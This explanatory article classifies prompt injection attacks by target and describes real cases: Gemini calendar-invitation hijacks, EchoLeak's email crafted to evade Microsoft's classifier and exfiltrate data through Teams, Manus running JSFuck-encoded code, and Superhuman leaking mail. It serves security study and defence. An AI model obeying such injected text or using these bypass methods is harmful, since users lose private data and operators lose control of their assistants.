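# Prompt injection attacks classified by target: one user, the model itself, or users reached through the model

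## What is a prompt injection, and who is involved in one?

A prompt injection is text from an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever runs or uses the application. The attacker may type the text into a chat window, or leave it in an email, a web page or a CV for the model to read later. For example, a recruiter's software might use a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate might hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. If the model follows that line, the candidate has influenced the result without having access to the recruiter's software. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used this example to explain the problem to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

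### How the model's input comes together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next token, appends it and predicts again. An application therefore has to put everything the model should use into that one sequence. The system prompt usually comes first and holds the standing instructions of the operator, the organisation that built the application. The user's message follows, and many applications also add outside data, such as search results or the text of a file.

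The format guide that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models shows how the messages are joined. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message.) Software turns the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking each message's start, role and end. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model first produces a request to call a weather function. The application runs the function, puts the result in a new message under the tool's name, adds that message to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The model therefore receives the temperature reading in the same token sequence as the operator's rules. OpenAI ranks the roles to resolve conflicts between instructions, with system at the top and tool output at the bottom.

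That ranking depends on the model's learned behaviour, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Databases, by contrast, have an enforced protection against SQL injection. In that attack, an attacker types a fragment of SQL (the language of database queries) into a web form, and a carelessly built site pastes it into a query and runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the text, whatever it contains. David C argues that this fix cannot be applied to a language model, because the model only predicts the next token and does not handle instructions and data separately.

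Measurements support him. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) devised a formal measure of the separation and found that every model tested fell well short. Careful prompting and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages inside different role tags, so that the probes could learn only how the tags affect the model's internal state. They then removed the tags from a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as user text. In gpt-oss-20b, the passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average probability of 85 per cent, against 2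 per cent for user text.

A probe gives indirect evidence, since it detects what correlates with a role. The same researchers also tried a more direct test. They forged reasoning to make models comply with harmful requests, then had another model rewrite the forgeries in a different style while keeping the argument intact. The rewritten attacks mostly failed. On their account, a model infers who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which the attacker controls. Because current architectures have no built-in border between instructions and data, *ASIDE* (2025) proposes adding one by rotating the numerical representations of data tokens.

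### A translator that stops translating

Suppose an operator's system prompt tells an assistant to translate whatever the user submits from English into French. A user submits a letter containing a sentence that orders the reader to drop the translation and write a silly phrase instead. A competent translator would translate that sentence like any other. A model that obeys it writes the silly phrase and leaves the letter in English. The model's input contained two commands in ordinary prose, one from the operator and one from the letter, and the model wrongly followed the one from the letter.

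Riley Goodside posted almost exactly this example on Twitter on 11 September 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3. He then added a warning to the operator's instruction that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 still followed the directions in the text. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared it to SQL injection, because developers were building GPT-3 applications by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed. He hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. By April 2023, Willison thought keeping the two separate would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures of the time.

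Others had noticed the problem a few months earlier. The firm Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its account that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the private report, a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack". Attempts as blunt as Goodside's now mostly fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested ignored it, but the same command often worked when forged reasoning was attached.

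Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, divided the early attacks on GPT-3 into two kinds by the attacker's goal. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model do a different task from the one it was given. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes the model reveal its system prompt, which the operator may regard as a trade secret. Both happened in September 2022 to a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. One user got the bot to recite its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work "in the 'we' form". Another told it to threaten the president, and the bot replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

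Goal hijacking does little harm when it only makes a model post an absurd tweet. It became serious when models began to act for people, because an attacker could then substitute a task such as forwarding someone's email or uploading a file of passwords.

### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal version. The model receives a context

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, the contents of memory. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u* and treat everything in *d* as mere content. The attacker writes a text *x* and places it in *u*, which makes the injection direct, or in one of the segments of *d*, which makes it indirect. The injection succeeds if the model's response *R* violates the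 rules in *s*, or the user's original intent in *u*, and so achieves the attacker's objective *O*.

Since a model's output varies from run to run, success is a matter of probability. The attacker looks for the text that makes it as high as possible:

sup over *x* of Pr[ JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = True ]

JUDGE here is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the response achieves the objective in violation of the rules. An experiment's attack success rate estimates this probability for the texts the experimenters tried. It can be well below the maximum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ texts of just 50 tokens, far too many to test.

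In the translation example, *s* is the order to translate, *u* is the letter and *x* is the sentence halfway down. This is a direct injection if we classify by position. But suppose the user received the letter from a stranger and pasted it in. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar exploit, in which a website secretly adds an injection to text that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT. The attacker deceives the user and never touches the model's input. Damianakis and Psounis themselves, summarising the rules of several AI companies, list text quoted inside a user's message, along with web pages, as material that should carry no authority. It therefore seems better to classify injections by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the attacker types it into the model's own input. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it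 in content that the model reads while working for someone else, as with the pasted letter.

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection to the literature in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker prompted the model directly. Greshake's team found that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Bing Chat in the Microsoft Edge sidebar when it read the page. Assistants have since gained many more ways to take in outside text, mostly through retrieval, tools or memory.

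With retrieval, the application searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit one of those documents, or get a page into the search results, can add text to that input.

Tools are functions that the model can call, for instance to open a web page, run code or send an email. An agent is software that runs a model in a loop, giving it each tool's output as input for the next step. An injection can therefore reach the model through a tool's output, and the tools also determine how much damage the injection can do.

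Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations that the application adds to later ones. An injection saved in the notes can return in session after session, a possibility Greshake and colleagues raised in 2023.

### The disputed line with jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. Many people call this prompt injection too, but Willison (2024) objected in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and an injection as an attack that overrides an operator's or user's instructions, whatever the attacker's goal. An attack can be both. If a customer makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, that is only an injection, because the attack doesn't target safety training.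 If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there were no instructions to override.

Other sources relate jailbreaking to prompt injection differently. OWASP, a non-profit that has ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications since 2023, treats jailbreaking as a subtype. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines a jailbreak as an injection that causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat the two as successive steps of one attack. In their account, the injection is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context, and jailbreaking is whatever then gets the model past a limit that would otherwise have stopped it, including a limit in the system prompt. They concede that the boundary is often ill-defined.

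The choice of definition affects what one counts. If a model reads a hidden command and ignores it, Brodt and colleagues count the injection as completed, while Damianakis and Psounis count it as failed. If the shop's system prompt forbids any mention of competitors, the support bot's recommendation is a jailbreak under Brodt and colleagues' definition but not under Damianakis and Psounis's. The second definition is more useful for classifying attacks by target because it is based on whose instructions the attacker overrode.

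### The people involved

Companies that train models have names for most of the parties. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lists the "principals" whom its model serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its service, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has the same three sources of instructions, but it calls operators "developers" and uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts among the three. The provider trains and serves the model, the operator writes *s*, and the user writes *u*. One company can be both provider and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

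Everyone else is an outsider. Some outsiders write the web pages, emails and documents that end up in *d*. Others never interact with the model but are affected by what it does. The attacker may be a user or an outsider.

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. The operator often suffers, through a leaked system prompt or a bot that says embarrassing things in the company's name. The attack can also harm people whose data the bot can reach, though they may have had no part in it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker orders a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails.

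In indirect injection, by contrast, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the attacker as a third party and notes that in many cases the primary user is the one harmed. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model insert an image into its answer. The link to that image sends the private conversation to someone else.

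OWASP also counts accidental injections, which work the same way but have no attacker in the usual sense. For example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using a language model to polish a CV.

The user is not always the main victim of an indirect injection. In the recruitment case, the user is the recruiter, who gets a misleading score and perhaps wastes an hour on an interview. The candidate who loses that interview slot is an outsider and probably never learns that a model read the CVs. An attacker can also affect more people without more effort. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, whether the attacker was targeting one of those users, the model they all share, or nobody in particular.

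## How are prompt injections sorted by their target?

Prompt injections fall into three classes, depending on whether the attacker targets one person, a model or assistant that many people share, or nobody in particular.

A single-user attack targets a chosen person or account, such as a clerk who pays a company's invoices. A model-level attack targets the model or the deployed assistant itself, regardless of who is using it. In a middleman attack, the attacker leaves the injection somewhere outside the system, and the model passes it on to whichever users come along.

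Every injection acts on a model, but in a model-level attack the attacker wants something that belongs to the assistant as a whole: its system prompt, the data it holds for everybody, its availability, or its behaviour towards all its users. Model-level attacks also include any change to shared state, which is anything inside the system that several users' sessions use, such as the model's weights, a common memory or a document index.

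### A test for sorting attacks

Three questions, taken in order, put an attack in one class:

1. Does the attack aim at the model or deployed assistant itself, or alter something inside the system that other users share? If so, it is a model-level attack.
2. If not, did the attacker select the person or account? If so, it is a single-user attack.
3. If neither is true, does the model carry the injection to whoever comes along? Then it is a middleman attack.

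The order of these questions is a working convention, and it matters when an attacker uses shared state to reach one person. Suppose the attacker plants a false rule in a sales team's shared memory, hoping that the manager's assistant will act on it. Every colleague's session reads the same rule. Asking about shared state first makes this a model-level attack. That seems right for most purposes, because the rule can harm the colleagues whatever the attacker intended, and because the operator has to clean the memory, not just warn the manager. An investigator who mainly wanted to know the motive could reasonably ask first whom the attacker selected.

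Putting one piece of text in three places shows how the test works. The text states that a supplier has changed its bank details and instructs any assistant that reads it to give out a new account number.

The attacker first emails the prompt injection to a clerk whose assistant reads her inbox. This is a single-user attack because he chose her as the target and the email changes nothing that other people share.

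He then gets the same text into the company's document index, which the assistant searches whenever any employee asks a question. The attack is now model-level because he has altered shared state.

Finally, he posts the text on a public web page about the supplier, where assistants may find it through a web search. The page is outside the system and he hasn't selected anyone as a target, so this is a middleman attack.

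The index and the web page are hard to tell apart because retrieval works the same way for both, but the operator controls only the index. The operator can delete the entry from the index for everybody at once, but can only stop its assistant from reading the web page.

Operators may also trust the two sources differently. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026), a taxonomy of indirect injections, points out that an attacker who poisons a trusted resource can evade restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones. But trust would be a poor way to separate the classes, since each system has its own policy on what to trust. In one of the paper's examples, the system trusts all email from inside the organisation, including email from a malicious insider.

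Content can also move from outside to inside. If the operator copies the poisoned web page into its own index, the copy is shared state and the attack becomes model-level, even if the attacker does nothing more. Search engines also keep copies of web pages, so when one company runs both the search engine and the assistant, the attack could fit either class. The simplest rule is to count as inside only what the operator or provider keeps for the assistant's own use.

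An attack can persist across one user's conversations without affecting other users. Chang and colleagues describe an injection in a document about Albert Einstein that Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised for a user. After the summary, Copilot asked whether it had been helpful, and either answer caused it to store a malicious instruction in its memory, which then influenced later conversations. If only that user's sessions use the memory, the attack changed nothing that others share. It would be a single-user attack if the attacker sent the document to the user, and a middleman attack if the attacker published it for anyone to find.

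Attacks on groups are hard to classify. Greshake and colleagues imagine a government that wants to identify journalists working on a sensitive subject, so it plants an injection on pages those journalists are likely to visit. Under the test, this is a middleman attack because the attacker has not chosen a particular person, but the distinction is less clear if only three journalists in the world cover the subject.

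### The nearest published scheme

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) is the published scheme closest to this one. It classifies attacks by target (the user, the model or a third party) and by which of three long-standing information security properties they threaten. Confidentiality means that only authorised people have access to the interaction, integrity means that nobody changes it on the way, and availability means that people can use the service when they need it.

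In most of the attacks on the user that Derner and colleagues describe, the attacker gets between the user and the model, either by tapping network traffic or by running a fake service that passes queries on. The attacker can then eavesdrop, which breaches confidentiality, or alter the prompt or the response, which breaches integrity. Blocking either one, or adding to the prompt so that the answer becomes too long to be useful, reduces availability. Derner and colleagues note that attacks on the user depend on unauthorised access to this channel, whereas the attacker who emailed the clerk needed only her address.

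The categories still overlap somewhat. Derner and colleagues placed an instruction to answer incorrectly before a question about the capital of Spain, and ChatGPT answered "Lisbon". They call this prompt tampering, but it is also a prompt injection as defined earlier, because the model followed an attacker's text against the user's wishes.

They classify what they call prompt injection under the model, as an attack on its integrity. The poisoned email to the clerk would presumably go there too, and the classification would not show that the attacker chose her. Other entries under the model match the model-level class well. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker holds many misleading conversations with a chatbot, hoping that the provider will train later models on them. In an intensive prompt attack, the attacker sends requests that take so much computation that the service slows down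 for everyone else.

The largest difference is in who the third parties are. For Derner and colleagues, they are people outside the conversation. The attacker is usually the user, who gets the model to write disinformation, malware or a phishing email and then sends it to the victims. For example, Derner and colleagues had ChatGPT write an email about a pay rise that would lead employees to open a dangerous Excel attachment. Those employees may never have used a language model. A middleman attack harms the model's own users, and the attacker takes no part in their conversations.

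### Schemes that sort by something else

The division into selected user, shared model and passing users seems to have no single standard source. Damianakis and Psounis read 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Their main comparison lists what 29 of them sort by, and none uses this division. That is only moderate evidence that nobody has published it, because Derner and colleagues' scheme is also missing from the 29.

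Some schemes sort attacks by the harm done. Greshake and colleagues use six threats: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They chose threats over techniques because they expected techniques to change as models improved. They separately list who can be hit, and that list comes close to the three classes. An attack may target masses of people indiscriminately, as with a generic scam; specific individuals or entities, such as the recipients of an email; or the service itself, by overloading it.

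They add automated systems that run with little oversight, which the three-part division does not treat as a separate class. The applicant who hid a line in his CV attacked such a system, and perhaps no recruiter was watching when the model read it. Cases like this are part of the reason the definition of a single-user attack includes selected accounts. The applicant chose the employer whose software would score him, even if he did not know who worked there.

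*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, drawn from 932 papers, by target and technique. It uses "target" to mean what the attack compromises, which can be the model's safety training, its tools, private information or the running of the service, rather than whom the attacker is after. An injection that makes an assistant leak a file therefore has the same target whether the attacker chose the file's owner or planted the injection to catch anyone.

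Other researchers sort injections by the route the text takes. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) separates direct from indirect injections, then divides the direct ones by how they get round restrictions and the indirect ones by route. An active injection is sent straight to a system, for example by email. A passive one is left in a public source. A user-driven one relies on tricking a person into pasting it in. A virtual one enters through the data used to train the model to follow instructions.

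These routes partly predict the class. An attack sent by email usually has a chosen recipient, one placed in a public source usually has no particular victim, and training data is always shared. Exceptions include a mass mailing and a web page written to target one man known to look up his own name. Rossi and colleagues recorded each attack's target, such as ChatGPT or an email assistant, while collecting their examples, but they did not sort the attacks by target.

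*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) classifies attacks by their route, the nature of their payload, and how they spread or persist. The third criterion is relevant to how many people an attack reaches, though an injection can persist for years in one person's notes without reaching anyone else.

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the response the attacker wants. With a static objective, the model gives the same reply whatever the user asked. With a semi-dynamic objective, it produces the attacker's fixed content and then answers the user. With a dynamic objective, it works the attacker's content into a relevant answer, which makes the attack harder to notice.

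Their method also deals with a difficulty that many attackers face, which is that they don't know what the user will ask. The attacker therefore needs one text *S* that works across many instructions *I* and many pieces of data *D*:

minimise over *S* the sum, for all *n* and *m*, of J( LM( *I*ₙ ⊕ *D*ₘ ⊕ *S* ) )

Here LM is the model's response to the joined text, and J measures how far that response is from the one the attacker wants. Using five training examples, Liu and colleagues found texts that succeeded about half the time on average against Llama 2, while handwritten attacks mostly failed. Their search needs access to the model's internals, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this success rate is a poor guide to today's assistants. The formula is still relevant to any target, because the man who emails the clerk may not know what she will ask her assistant either. An objective of any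 of the three kinds could therefore occur in any of the three classes.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, asks which component of an agent is vulnerable. The survey divides an agent into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination with other agents, and adds a scale for the time between planting an attack and its effect. Chu also describes the attacker along four dimensions:

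- position: an outsider, a malicious user, or someone who can tamper with the supply chain
- knowledge: anything from inputs and outputs alone to full access
- goal: a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- persistence: a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions

The attacker's position and the attack's persistence help classify a prompt injection, but neither identifies the people it was meant for. For example, an outsider can write to a particular clerk or publish a page for strangers to read.

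Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave the target out of their taxonomy, PIAtlas. They separate an injection's request (what the attacker wants done), its delivery (how the text reaches the model) and its construction (how the attacker builds the text so that the model complies), and they classify only the construction. One of their six classes is text that imitates a trusted part of the conversation. An attacker can use the same construction with different topics and channels, which makes the classes useful for testing models. But they concede that in many real incidents the delivery was the decisive part.

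Chang and colleagues use nine two-way distinctions, including whether the source is trusted, whether the user can see the text, and whether the injection changes what the agent retains for later tasks. The last is close to the question about shared state, but a malicious rule counts as a change to the agent whether it is in a user's private memory or a team's common memory, even though only a rule in the common memory can affect colleagues.

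Standards bodies use other criteria. According to Damianakis and Psounis, NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capability, while OWASP's current entry on prompt injection sorts them by delivery, propagation and encoding. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts them by tactics and techniques. Damianakis and Psounis find that the three share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

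| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Place of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Derner and colleagues | Target, crossed with confidentiality, integrity and availability | User, model or third party |
| Greshake and colleagues | Threat | A separate account of who can be hit |
| Iyer and colleagues | What the attack compromises, and by what technique | "Target" means the thing compromised |
| Rossi and colleagues | Direct or indirect, then method or route | Noted for each attack, not used for sorting |
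| *Prompt Injection 2.0* | Delivery, type of payload, spread or persistence | Partly implied by the spread |
| Liu and colleagues | Static, semi-dynamic or dynamic objective | None |
| Chu | Component and timing; attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence | The component attacked |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction, kept apart from request and delivery | Left out on purpose |
| Chang and colleagues | Nine properties of the text, the user's task and the system | Lasting changes to the agent, private or shared |
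| NIST | Attacker's objective and capability | Not the basis for sorting |
| OWASP (2026) | Delivery, propagation and encoding | Not the basis for sorting |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic and technique | Not the basis for sorting |

OWASP published its current list of risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names other entries on the list, including data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, hidden context exposure, and vector and embedding weaknesses. These probably cover parts of the model-level class. Judging by their names, a team that finds a poisoned document in its index could file the incident under prompt injection or one of these other entries.

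### If nobody can see the attacker's goal

The main objection to sorting by target is that investigators cannot observe an attacker's goal. They usually have only the injected text and the resulting damage, and the same text can serve several goals. For example, the paragraph about the supplier's bank details was identical in the email, the index and the web page.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. In a GitHub attack that Chang and colleagues discuss, an injection in a public repository was disguised as an ordinary issue report. When a user asked his agent to deal with the report, the agent took information from private repositories and published it in the public one. The attacker may have been targeting that project's owner or any developer who used an agent, and it may not be possible to tell which from the report alone.

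Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem. Chang and colleagues label an injection by its intended effects and recommend reporting its actual effects separately. They do this because an agent may behave differently from run to run, so a label based on the outcome would keep changing. This approach suits a benchmark, whose designers know what each attack is meant to do.

Iyer and colleagues also found that classifiers mostly agree. Human annotators chose the same combination of target and technique for 86.1 per cent of 115 attacks, and a second language model assigned the same target as before to 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200. But these attacks were described in research papers, which normally explain what an attack is meant to do, while an injection found on a web page comes without that explanation.

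The test depends less on the attacker's goals than the objection implies, because investigators can often observe how a text was delivered, where it is and how long it keeps working. An operator can search its document index and shared memory for the text, and can look up which users' sessions read it. It can also remove the original and check whether the effect continues, as it may if the agent has already stored a malicious rule. If the text was sent by email, the operator can see who received it. Some injections also contain a condition, which Chang and colleagues note may concern the user's identity. An injection that works only for one named person is fairly good evidence that the attacker selected her.

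The same text can belong to different classes depending on where it appears, so an attack that spreads needs a separate label for each step. Greshake and colleagues built a test application in which an email assistant read a poisoned message and forwarded it to the contacts in the user's address book. The attacker may well have chosen the first recipient but did not choose the contacts, so the two steps can belong to different classes.

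This reply works better for shared state than for selection. A clerk who finds a poisoned email in her inbox cannot tell whether the attacker sent it only to her or to ten thousand clerks. Her email provider might be able to tell, so it might classify the same message differently.

Persistence can also be hard to see. Chu points out that when an attack goes through long-term memory, planting it looks like a normal write and using it later looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Seeing both requires comparing the memory across sessions, and often only the operator or provider has the records to do that. An incident report should therefore record the location, route and duration as facts, and the attacker's choice of victim as an inference that later evidence may overturn.

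## How is an attack on one particular user set up?

An attack on one chosen user usually has five stages. The attacker picks a person, finds a channel that her assistant reads, and places the injected text there. He then waits until an ordinary request loads the text into the model's context, and exploits her account's data or permissions. He doesn't need her password, because her assistant already has access to the account.

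An attacker needs little information to target a particular user. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, assuming an attacker who knew the victim's email address and had no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. The attacker might be a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is, a burglar who wants a window opened, or a fan obsessed with a celebrity. An email address was also enough to attack people who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a write-up of attacks on workplace assistants. Brodt and colleagues, who divide attacks into stages borrowed from the study of malware, found no reconnaissance stage in one of the Gemini attacks.

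The attacker also has to know or guess that the victim has connected an assistant to something outsiders can write to. That guess will often be wrong. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 report by Menlo, in which 36 per cent of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 27 per cent to their calendars. But a wrong guess does the attacker almost no harm, since the email sits in the victim's inbox.

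Next, the text has to reach the user's inbox or calendar. A spam filter may stop an email, and calendar settings may block a stranger's invitation. Google and Microsoft also run classifiers that try to catch injections before the model acts on them.

The attacker usually cannot make the victim ask her assistant anything, so he has to put his instructions where an everyday request will load them. A calendar invitation is a dependable place, because a question about today's meetings loads the calendar. An email is less dependable when the assistant searches thousands of documents, because it may never retrieve that one. Some agents check the inbox on a schedule, so they can load a malicious email without any request from the victim.

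Finally, the model has to follow the text, and the assistant must have a permission that is useful to the attacker. An attacker who wants data also needs a way to get it out. A confirmation box can still stop the attack if the victim reads it before clicking.

### The calendar invitation

In most of their demonstrations, Nassi and colleagues put the injection in the title of a meeting invitation. Google Calendar lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply to the email. Either of the stricter settings would block a stranger. The researchers think most people keep the default, though they give no measurements. They also point out that a spouse or colleague would count as a known sender.

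The victim then asks Gemini about her upcoming events. Gemini's assistants use a central model, the orchestrator, which plans the work and hands tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home appliances and so on. The calendar agent fetches the events and returns their titles, including the injected one, to the orchestrator.

Google had anticipated part of this problem, so only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. But the orchestrator still had to read each agent's output. The injected title contained an instruction to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then call a different agent. When the victim read her list of meetings and thanked the assistant, the orchestrator started the agent that the attacker wanted.

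The researchers used only their own accounts. They turned on a boiler and the lights in an apartment, opened its windows and deleted a calendar event. They also started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, found a phone's location from its internet address, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. An injection in an email's subject line could also start the Zoom call or leak the subject of another email.

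The paper lists 14 scenarios, but three rest on argument or earlier work. The researchers cite someone else's demonstration for false memories. They infer the phishing attack from one in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project with a link, and a self-spreading worm from the email theft. They rate ten of the 14 risks as high or worse on a scale adapted from the car industry. They give nearly all the attacks the same likelihood score, so the ratings differ mostly because of how bad each outcome would be. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, without measuring how often they would.

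The researchers told Google about the techniques in February 2025. By late June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of injections. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had run most of them on its public products.

Attackers could still use calendar invitations a year later. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes an August 2026 presentation by the security firm Zenity, whose researchers had hijacked AI browsers and browser assistants through invitations, emails and social media posts. One invitation let them take over a PC through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Perplexity fixed that flaw, but Google was the only one of the five makers to patch everything Zenity reported.

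### EchoLeak

Calendars are small enough for an assistant to read a week of events at once. Microsoft 365 Copilot, however, answers employees' questions by searching an organisation's mail, files and chats, so an attacker who emails one employee must first get the message to the top of the search results.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the research team Aim Labs did this. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to click on anything or mention the email, but she still has to ask Copilot a question.

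The email first had to get past Microsoft's injection classifier, so Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant. Ordinary work emails often contain instructions to their recipients, so the classifier let this one through.

To explain the retrieval stage, Ravia assumes that Copilot uses a common method in which software turns each passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the vector *q* of the user's question with the vector *e* of each stored passage:

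sim(*q*, *e*) = *q* · *e* / ( |*q*| |*e*| )

The software loads the passages most similar to the user's question *q*. An email on a single topic has one vector, so only questions close to that topic will retrieve it. The attacker could study the victim and guess what she is likely to ask, but Ravia says this retrieves the email relatively rarely. A long email works better because the software splits it into passages *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ, and only one of them needs to match. The email's best score is the maximum of sim(*q*, *e*ᵢ), which adding a passage on a new topic can never lower.

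Aim Labs therefore wrote an email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a staff matter such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's search works.

The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the context and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot normally deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. The researchers used that format for an image instead of a link, because a browser fetches images automatically.

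The last obstacle was that Microsoft's page let the browser load images only from listed sites, and the attacker's server was not listed. But the list included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The victim's browser therefore requested the image through Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and delivered the stolen data as part of the address. The attacker also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

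The attack could expose whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, but not the whole mailbox at once.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it a "real-world" exploit, but that refers to the product, not to any victims. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

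Aim's publications conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. According to the Q&A on Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, an administrator could have made Copilot ignore this email, but it would also have ignored messages from customers and suppliers.

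*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar gap that appeared in another product within months. When a user asked Superhuman's email assistant to summarise recent mail, an injection in one message made it submit the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts those forms, and a form will record data from an image request. The company has since fixed the flaw.

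### The email that Manus tried to decode

Manus is an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, and users can connect it to Gmail. In 2026, TechRadar reported on tests in which security researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and warned the user.

Salt Labs concluded from the response that Manus had started to carry out the instruction before a separate security mechanism interrupted it, although the response looked like a successful defence. The attacker would then only need an instruction that the mechanism did not recognise as dangerous.

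The researchers tried several encodings and eventually used JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with a handful of punctuation characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran it as code on a server. The user got the warning only after the code had run.

The researchers' test code was a basic JavaScript statement, and it produced the expected output. This showed that a stranger's email could run code in the agent's environment, though the researchers did not go on to steal anything. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

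The case is also a borderline example of prompt injection, because Manus may only have been trying to work out what the email said, whereas in EchoLeak the model followed the attacker's instructions. An attacker can exploit that behavior too if he knows that the agent has tools for running code.

### Attacks through the victim's browser

An attacker who has malicious code in the victim's browser doesn't need to go through her inbox, because the code can change her message on its way to the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) simulated this attack.

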